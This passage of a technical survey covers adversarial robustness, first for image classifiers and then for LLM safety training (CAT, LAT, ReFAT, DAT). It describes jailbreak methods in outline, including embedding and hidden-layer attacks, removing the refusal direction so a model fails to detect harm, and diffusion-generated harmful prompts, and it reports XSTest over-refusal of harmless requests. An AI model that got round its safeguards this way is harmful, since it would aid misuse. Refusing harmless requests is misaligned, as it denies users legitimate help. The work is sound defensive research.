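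Ghosh and colleagues repeated their test on chest X-rays, with 852 labelled images of patients with and without COVID-19 and 5,910 unlabelled ones. Robust accuracy was 56% with a selected tenth of the unlabelled images, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with all of them. These results are weak evidence. The labelled images were split evenly between the two classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50%. The test set contained a fifth of the labelled images, about 170, so the difference between 53% and 56% is about five images.

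Images from a diffusion model trained only on the labelled training set add no information to that set, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still applies. But they can help a network that needs far more examples than the bound requires, and on CIFAR-10 generated images raised robust accuracy by 9 points. The diffusion model in effect estimates the data manifold, and this estimate is useful for norm-ball robustness when it provides new centres for the balls.

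### The limits of scale

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares the robustness of 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the images, or altered their style, with no limit on the size of the change. On average, each tenfold increase in training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.16 percentage points.

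Most of that effect is due to model size, because the models trained on larger datasets were usually larger too. When the analysis separated the two, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, data alone would account for about 2 points. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many came close but did not beat it.

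These figures are weak evidence about adversarial training on norm balls, because the study tested existing models under other kinds of attack. The same paper summarises more relevant work by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). They trained CIFAR-10 networks of various sizes on large generated datasets and found that robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks rises with the size of the model and the dataset but levels off near 90%. Higher-quality generated images reduce the computation needed, and poor images limit the gains from larger models and datasets.

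Part of the remaining 10% comes from attacked images that also fool people. Some balls of the usual L-infinity radius therefore do contain images that no longer match the original label, a question left open by the blends of Kienitz and colleagues. More training data cannot fix these cases, because a network that correctly labels such an image by what it shows is marked wrong.

The size of a change poorly predicts whether people will still label an image correctly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people sorted photographs into ten classes through geometric patterns far more visible than any perturbation of 8/255. Even with the heaviest pattern, their average accuracy was above 93%, while the best models misclassified about 13% of the images. A perturbation set that follows human judgement would include these patterned images and leave out the small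 changes that fool people. No norm ball can do this, because one large enough to include the patterned images would also include the small changes.

### Learning a perturbation set from pairs of images

Someone who wants such a set has to describe it or learn it from examples. Wong and Kolter proposed learning perturbation sets from pairs of images in 2020. In each pair, the second image is an altered version of the first, such as the same room under a different lamp. A generator g takes the original image x and a short code z that describes the change, and learns to reproduce the altered image. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from small codes:

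$$U(x)=\{\,g(x,z) : \|z\|\le r\,\}.$$

Adversarial training then searches over z, just as on-manifold training searches over an image's own code. If z is a single number for brightness, the adversary looks for the brightness that maximizes the classifier's loss.

Pairs need no class labels. If a change affects every image in much the same way, the generator may be able to learn it from pairs showing one group of objects and apply it to others. But the set can contain only the kinds of change that the pairs show. A generator trained on lighting changes does not give the adversary pixel noise to use, so robustness to the learned set does not imply robustness to a norm ball. Someone also has to collect the pairs, since an ordinary collection of unlabelled photographs does not contain them.

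### What it costs to estimate a manifold

Unlabelled photographs can instead help locate the data manifold. The number needed depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension k.

If n examples are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and neighbours are joined by straight lines, the midpoint of each line lies 1 − cos(π/n) inside the circle. This error is 0.049 with 10 examples and 0.012 with 20. Halving the spacing reduces the error to about a quarter, because the gap between a smooth curve and a line joining two nearby points on it is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them.

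Since halving the spacing takes 2ᵏ times as many examples, the error of an estimate made from flat pieces shrinks as

$$\text{error}\ \propto\ n^{-2/k}.$$

Reducing the error to a quarter takes 1,024 times as many examples when k is 10, and about 17 million times as many when k is 24. The values 10 and 24 are the two estimates of the dimension of natural images mentioned earlier. As in the covering argument, the codimension makes no difference.

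The direction of the surface is harder to estimate than its position. With 10 examples on the circle, a line joining two neighboring examples meets the circle at an angle of 18° at each end. Doubling the number of examples to 20 halves the angle to 9°, but it cuts the position error to a quarter. An adversary who moves 0.5 in a direction that is wrong by 18° ends up about 0.15 away from the true tangent line. Methods such as TART, which measure how much of a perturbation points along the manifold, depend on these directions.

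The formula assumes that the examples lie exactly on the manifold and that the learner knows only that the surface is smooth. Noise makes the problem harder, but knowing more about the surface can make it much easier, as in FONTS, where Stutz and colleagues knew exactly how every image was generated. Neural generators may also exploit regularities that flat pieces don't capture. The formula is therefore a reason for caution in the general case, but it does not predict how many photographs a diffusion model needs.

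The number of examples that nearest neighbour requires also grows exponentially with k, but estimating the manifold requires no labels. Like pseudo-labelling, estimating the manifold therefore replaces labelled data with unlabelled data.

### When the learner does not know the set

An estimate of the manifold describes where data occur but not what an attacker will do. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that is given no information about the perturbation set and can only query an attacker. In each query, the learner submits a model and a labelled example. The attacker either confirms that the model is right on every input in that example's perturbation set or returns an altered input that the model gets wrong.

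Their simplest method goes through the training examples one by one. Whenever the attacker succeeds, the learner corrects its model using the altered input. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. Adversarial training with PGD has the same form, except that PGD can fail to find an attack that would succeed.

The number of corrections is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class of models. This dimension is the most mistakes an opponent can force the best learner to make by choosing examples one at a time, with labels that some model in the class fits perfectly. For example, with 1,024 thresholds on a line, a learner that always guesses with the middle remaining threshold eliminates half of them at each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. An opponent can force all 10, so the Littlestone dimension is 10, while the VC dimension is 1.

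Montasser and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needed is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\text{Littlestone dimension}+\log(1/\delta)}{\text{permitted robust error}},$$

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For the 1,024 thresholds and a robust error of 1%, the first term is 1,000 before the constant. The number of requests to the attacker is at most the number of training examples times the Littlestone dimension, or ten times as many in this case.

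In a second method, the number of training examples depends on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension. The dual VC dimension is a related measure that swaps the roles of models and inputs. However, the bound on requests to the attacker becomes exponential in these dimensions. Both methods have weaker sample bounds than Montasser's later guarantee of order v/n for a known perturbation set. This does not prove that learning without knowing the set requires more examples, because the bounds for the unknown set may be loose.

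Clean data cannot replace requests to the attacker. Montasser and colleagues construct a case in which the learner knows the data distribution completely but does not know which of many perturbation sets the attacker uses. For the 1,024 thresholds, any learner needs at least about five requests. The minimum grows without limit for richer classes, and a class with infinite Littlestone dimension cannot be learned this way.

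Unlabelled photographs can show where the data manifold lies, but they give no evidence that an attacker will stay on it. A researcher who shapes the perturbation set from the data is assuming that the manifold is related to the attacker's behaviour.

Estimating a set that is too small can also cause a failure that more data won't fix. Gourdeau studies learners that can ask for counterexamples within a chosen distance of each training example. Robust learning becomes possible when this distance equals the adversary's, but if it is even slightly smaller, then for a wide variety of model classes no learner can succeed on every data distribution. Her result uses the definition in which each altered input has its own true label.

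With an imperfect attacker such as PGD, the guarantees of Montasser and colleagues cover only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if it does not adapt. A learned generator that misses part of the real threat has the same weakness.

### A ledger for 50,000 labels

The table compares ways to use extra data for CIFAR-10 when the labelled budget is 50,000 images. It counts the images collected, including any used to train a generator, separately from the images used in the final training run. The last column gives the change in robust accuracy under AutoAttack at about 8/255, relative to training on labelled images alone in the same study.

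| Use of extra data | Other images collected | Images in final training | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 500,000 | 550,000 | +9.4 points |
| Selected fifth of the photographs | 500,000 | 150,000 | +8.6 points |
| All generated images | None | 1,050,000 | +9.2 points |
| Generated boundary images | None | 250,000 | +8.2 points |
| Tangent directions (TART) | None | 50,000 | +0.2 to +1.6 points |

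The first four rows use results from Ghosh and colleagues. The entry "None" for generated images assumes that the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, as it was in the experiments with boundary images. If it had been trained on a larger collection, that collection would belong in the second column.

TART, in the last row, is the closest match among methods that shape the set or use the manifold to guide the attack, because it also estimates the manifold from the training images alone. Its gain is much smaller, but the comparison is indirect because Yi and colleagues started from a lower robust accuracy and tested different training methods. DMAT's results point the same way, since adding on-manifold examples slightly lowered robustness to pixel attacks.

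The experiments on extra data did not test this choice either. Carmon and colleagues found that robust self-training did 3 to 6 points better than data augmentation and virtual adversarial training, which trains a network to give consistent answers around unlabelled images without assigning pseudo-labels. Ghosh and colleagues compared ways of choosing images. Both groups used norm balls throughout, so their results do not show what using the same photographs or diffusion model to shape the perturbation set would have achieved.

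The total number of training images needs to be counted most carefully when few of them are labelled. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from all but 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and still exceeded the robust accuracy of TRADES with all 50,000 labels. Their network trained on the 8,000 labelled images, the other 42,000 without labels and the 500,000 photographs. That is 550,000 images, 11 times as many as TRADES used.

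The count of 8,000 labels may also be too low. Carmon and colleagues selected the 500,000 photographs from 80 million using a classifier they had trained to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and reject everything else. If that classifier learned from the full training set, all 50,000 labels influenced the result through the choice of photographs. The same problem arises with the class-specific generators of Stutz and colleagues.

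## Perturbation sets inside language models

Norm balls suit images because pixels are numbers that an adversary can change slightly. Language models take tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an adversary can replace "good" with "fine" or "bad" but cannot move it slightly toward either. Counting the changed tokens is a poor measure of distance, because replacing one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it. Gradient methods such as PGD don't work directly on text because tokenization is not differentiable, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out.

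An attack on a language model can search over words, for example by trying synonyms, or perturb the model's internal vectors. Searching over words is slow. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that a single attack can take up to thousands of model evaluations. The internal vectors include embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that the model turns tokens into, and hidden vectors, which each layer computes from the previous ones. PGD works on both. According to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), researchers turned to embeddings and hidden layers because searching over tokens takes so much computation.

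A ball of internal vectors does not correspond to a set of texts. It includes points that no attacker could type, because most points near the embedding of "good" are not the embedding of any token. It may also leave out text that an attacker could type, such as a translation of the whole prompt. Researchers therefore have to check robustness to internal perturbations against attacks that use real text.

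### Measuring dimension layer by layer

*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) uses the data manifold to choose which layer to perturb. It estimates each layer's intrinsic dimension I from r₁ and r₂, the distances from each text's vector to its two nearest neighbours. The study first appeared in 2024 as *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*.

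In I dimensions, the volume within a distance r grows as r^I. If points are spread evenly at that scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>t\right)=t^{-I}.$$

The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a curve, where the intrinsic dimension I is 1, and 7% further away in 10 dimensions. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/I, so an average of 0.1 indicates a dimension of 10. Altinisik and colleagues divide the estimated dimension by the number of coordinates in the layer to compare layers of different widths.

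They also measured how far attacks push inputs off the manifold, which they approximated by a flat surface through the layer's main directions of variation. Attacked inputs tended to lie further off this surface in layers with a low relative dimension. This makes sense, because when a point on a 10-dimensional manifold in 768-dimensional space is perturbed in a random direction, on average 1.3% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold.

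Relative dimension falls with depth in BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoder models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as classification. It rises with depth in image models and in the decoder models tested (LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral), which generate text.

Altinisik and colleagues assume that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve clean accuracy. Their method, SMAAT, therefore perturbs the layer with the lowest dimension, where attacks leave the manifold most. On-manifold training for images has the opposite aim. The perturbation set is still a ball of fixed radius, and the data determine only which layer it is in.

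### Robustness and clean accuracy

In BERT and RoBERTa, SMAAT perturbs the last layer. Altinisik and colleagues froze everything before it and trained only the final classifier on perturbed versions of the vector that summarises each text. They compared this with FreeLB++, which perturbs the embeddings. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy, followed by its average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks.

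| Data | Ordinary training | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.5% / 34.2% | 95.1% / 47.1% | 94.6% / 73.5% |
| Film reviews | 92.2% / 8.7% | 93.2% / 32.6% | 92.2% / 67.4% |
| Business reviews | 97.0% / 8.0% | 95.6% / 10.6% | 97.0% / 75.9% |

RoBERTa's robust accuracy rose to between 73% and 83%, and its clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. FreeLB++ gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in four of the six cases, which fits the premise about on-manifold examples.

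SMAAT achieved these gains without changing how BERT turns a text into a vector. Either the original classifier's boundary was badly placed among those vectors, or the new classifier's scores were harder to exploit for the attacks, which use those scores to choose words. An attack designed for SMAAT would help distinguish these explanations.

Experiments on different layers give some support to the choice of layer. When Altinisik and colleagues perturbed successively deeper layers of BERT, robustness to a word-substitution attack rose and clean accuracy stayed about the same. But depth and dimension change together within BERT, so either could have caused the gain in robustness. Perturbing the last layer of an image transformer or of LLaMA-2 did no better than ordinary training, as expected from the dimension measurements. These models also differ from BERT in other ways, though.

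The datasets contained about 120,000 news items, 50,000 film reviews and 63,000 business reviews, and the study did not vary the number of training texts. It also tested safety filters, which are classifiers that flag harmful prompts, using two training sets. With 640 training prompts, SMAAT raised BERT's detection of attacked harmful prompts from 0% to 100%. With about 88,000 prompts from another collection, it raised detection from 26.4% to 51.6%. The collections differ in difficulty, and even the ordinary filter made no errors on the smaller collection's unaltered prompts, so these results do not mean that fewer prompts are better.

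### The saving in running time

SMAAT saves computation because its attack runs only through the layers after the perturbation, whereas PGD normally runs through the whole network at every step. In a 12-layer model with five attack steps, ordinary adversarial training needs 60 layer passes for the attack and 12 for the weight update. SMAAT needs about 5 for the attack and 12 for the update, which is 24% of the ordinary total. With three attack steps, the figure is 31%.

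These rough counts agree with the 2024 version of the study, which reports that SMAAT needs 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. The abstract of the 2025 version instead reports that SMAAT reduces GPU time by 25–33%. If standard adversarial training took 12 hours, SMAAT would take 3 to 4 hours under the first claim and 8 to 9 under the second. The 2024 version also reports that training was about three times as fast, which supports the larger saving.

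None of this saving applies to decoder models. Their lowest dimension is in the first layer, so SMAAT reduces to standard adversarial training there.

### Balls of fixed radius in embeddings and hidden layers

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains decoder models on perturbed embeddings to prevent them from giving harmful answers. One part of the loss trains the model to resist embedding attacks on harmful requests, and the other uses ordinary data to keep the model useful. On five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, CAT greatly improved robustness to attacks made of real text. The method again saves computation, because computing attacks in embedding space takes orders of magnitude less of it than searching over tokens.

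Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden vectors instead. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) extended the approach. In the reimplementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), each training example has a prompt, a harmful answer and a harmless answer. PGD takes 16 steps to find the perturbation that most favours the harmful answer, and training then makes the harmless answer more likely. The perturbations apply to the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with an L2 radius of 6.0.

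Using a single radius for every prompt raises the same question as using a fixed radius for images. A perturbation of length 6 may also be a larger relative change in some layers than in others, because hidden vectors can differ in length between layers. The reimplementation ran for 500 training steps and did not vary the number of prompts to test how many LAT needs.

Training can run on very few examples if it doesn't search for the worst perturbations. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise of a fixed size to selected hidden layers and trains the model to give its original response. Training takes 20 steps with two examples per step, for a total of 40 examples, or 160 if each of the four processors handled different examples. The robustness test used the same kind of random noise instead of an adversary's search, so any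 gain in sample efficiency is for robustness to this hidden-layer noise.

More recent work has kept the fixed ball and changed other parts of training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to prompts on which the attack does more damage, without changing the attack. It also describes earlier theory and experiments in which the length of adversarial text a model was protected against grew with the square of the length used in training. If the constant factor were 1, training with 10 added tokens would protect against 100. This would save computation, because shorter attacks take less computation to find. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) extends this line of theory to a simplified transformer with a ball of fixed radius in embedding space.

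### Perturbing along the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues replace the ball with a single direction estimated from data. They average a model's hidden vectors separately over 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This vector is called the refusal feature because it appears to determine whether a model refuses a request.

Their perturbation replaces a prompt's component along the refusal direction with the average for harmless prompts. Suppose the first coordinate is the refusal direction, and harmful prompts average 3 along it while harmless prompts average 1. The perturbation then moves a harmful prompt at (3.5, 2) to (1, 2). The second coordinate is unchanged, but the model can no longer use the first to detect the harm.

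Yu and colleagues tested whether real attacks do something similar. They applied four kinds of text attack to 400 harmful requests and found that successful attacks shifted the hidden vectors against the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When they restored the original average value along that direction, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is good evidence that the perturbation resembles what those attacks do, but an attack that works differently could still succeed.

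Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) applies the perturbation to harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse them anyway. Each example has one predetermined perturbation, so training needs no search. ReFAT re-estimates the refusal direction during training from random samples of harmful and harmless prompts, which takes only extra forward passes. Yu and colleagues report that it made three models more robust to a range of attacks, with much less computation than existing methods.

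The direction itself takes data to estimate. Subtracting the averages of two classes is essentially how the averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues finds its weights, and it is subject to the same noise. With n prompts of each kind, d coordinates and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each, the error in the estimate has a length of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}.$$

If d is 4,096 and the true averages are 10σ apart, the estimated direction is about 22° from the true one with 500 prompts of each kind, and about 52° with 50. These angles are only illustrative, because the noise in real hidden vectors is not independent across coordinates. Yu and colleagues used 500 prompts of each kind throughout their analysis, so it does not show how many ReFAT needs.

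Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs hidden-layer activations within a ball, does not remove the refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal direction computed from a LAT-trained Llama 2 7B was more effective for attacks than directions computed from models trained in other ways (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*).

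### Training on the distribution of prompts

Internal perturbations start from a training prompt, so they may miss harmful requests phrased very differently. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that this explains why models that resist elaborate attacks can fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Its method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds more varied prompts and perturbs the embeddings of each one with CAT.

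The new prompts come from a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts likely to lead to a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that most effectively produced harmful answers, or 1,600 in total. They set no effective limit on the radius of the embedding perturbations, so only the number of attack steps restricted the adversary.

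The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 100 test behaviours. An attack on a behaviour counts as successful if any of its attempts produces a harmful answer. MixAT combines token and embedding attacks. The last column is from XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Token search succeeds | Diffusion-written prompts succeed | Any of five attacks succeeds | XSTest |
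|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts without CAT | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Almost all of DAT's advantage over CAT on this model comes from the attack that uses prompts written by a diffusion model. DAT also generates its training data this way. On the other four attacks, the two methods differed by at most 5 points, and CAT did slightly better on two of them. DAT's advantage was broader on a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, where DAT also reduced the success of two other attacks by 9 and 14 points. None of the five attacks specifically tested translation or the past tense.

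Generated prompts did not replace the embedding attack. Without CAT, the model resisted diffusion-written prompts but failed on 88% of behaviours when an attack randomly altered the spelling and layout of requests. Similarly, extra photographs made image classifiers more robust only when combined with norm balls.

When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from 1 to 16 per behaviour (100 to 1,600 in total), the success rate of attacks written by a diffusion model fell from 54% to 22%. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the table partly because these models were more cautious, with XSTest scores of around 40%. Every run used the same kind of embedding attack, so the experiment shows the effect of adding prompts but doesn't test whether one perturbation set requires fewer prompts than another.

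The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour (1,600 in total) gave 39% robustness to diffusion-written attacks, compared with 46% for one effective prompt per behaviour (100 in total) and 78% for the 16 most effective. But finding the effective prompts meant generating 100,000 candidates and scoring the model's response to each, so the saving in training prompts required considerable computation. It also relied on a diffusion model already trained on a large amount of other text.

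Hu and colleagues prove that if the robust loss lies between −M and M, training on the generated distribution instead of the true one changes the expected loss by at most 2Mε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions for each harmful response, averaged over responses. A distance of 0.05 would limit the change to 0.1M. If the distributions hardly overlap, ε is close to 1 and the bound is close to 2M, the largest change possible. The theorem concerns the average over all prompts the diffusion model could generate, so it does not determine how many prompts a trainer needs to sample. It also does not cover the number of harmful behaviours, which stayed at 100 throughout the experiment.
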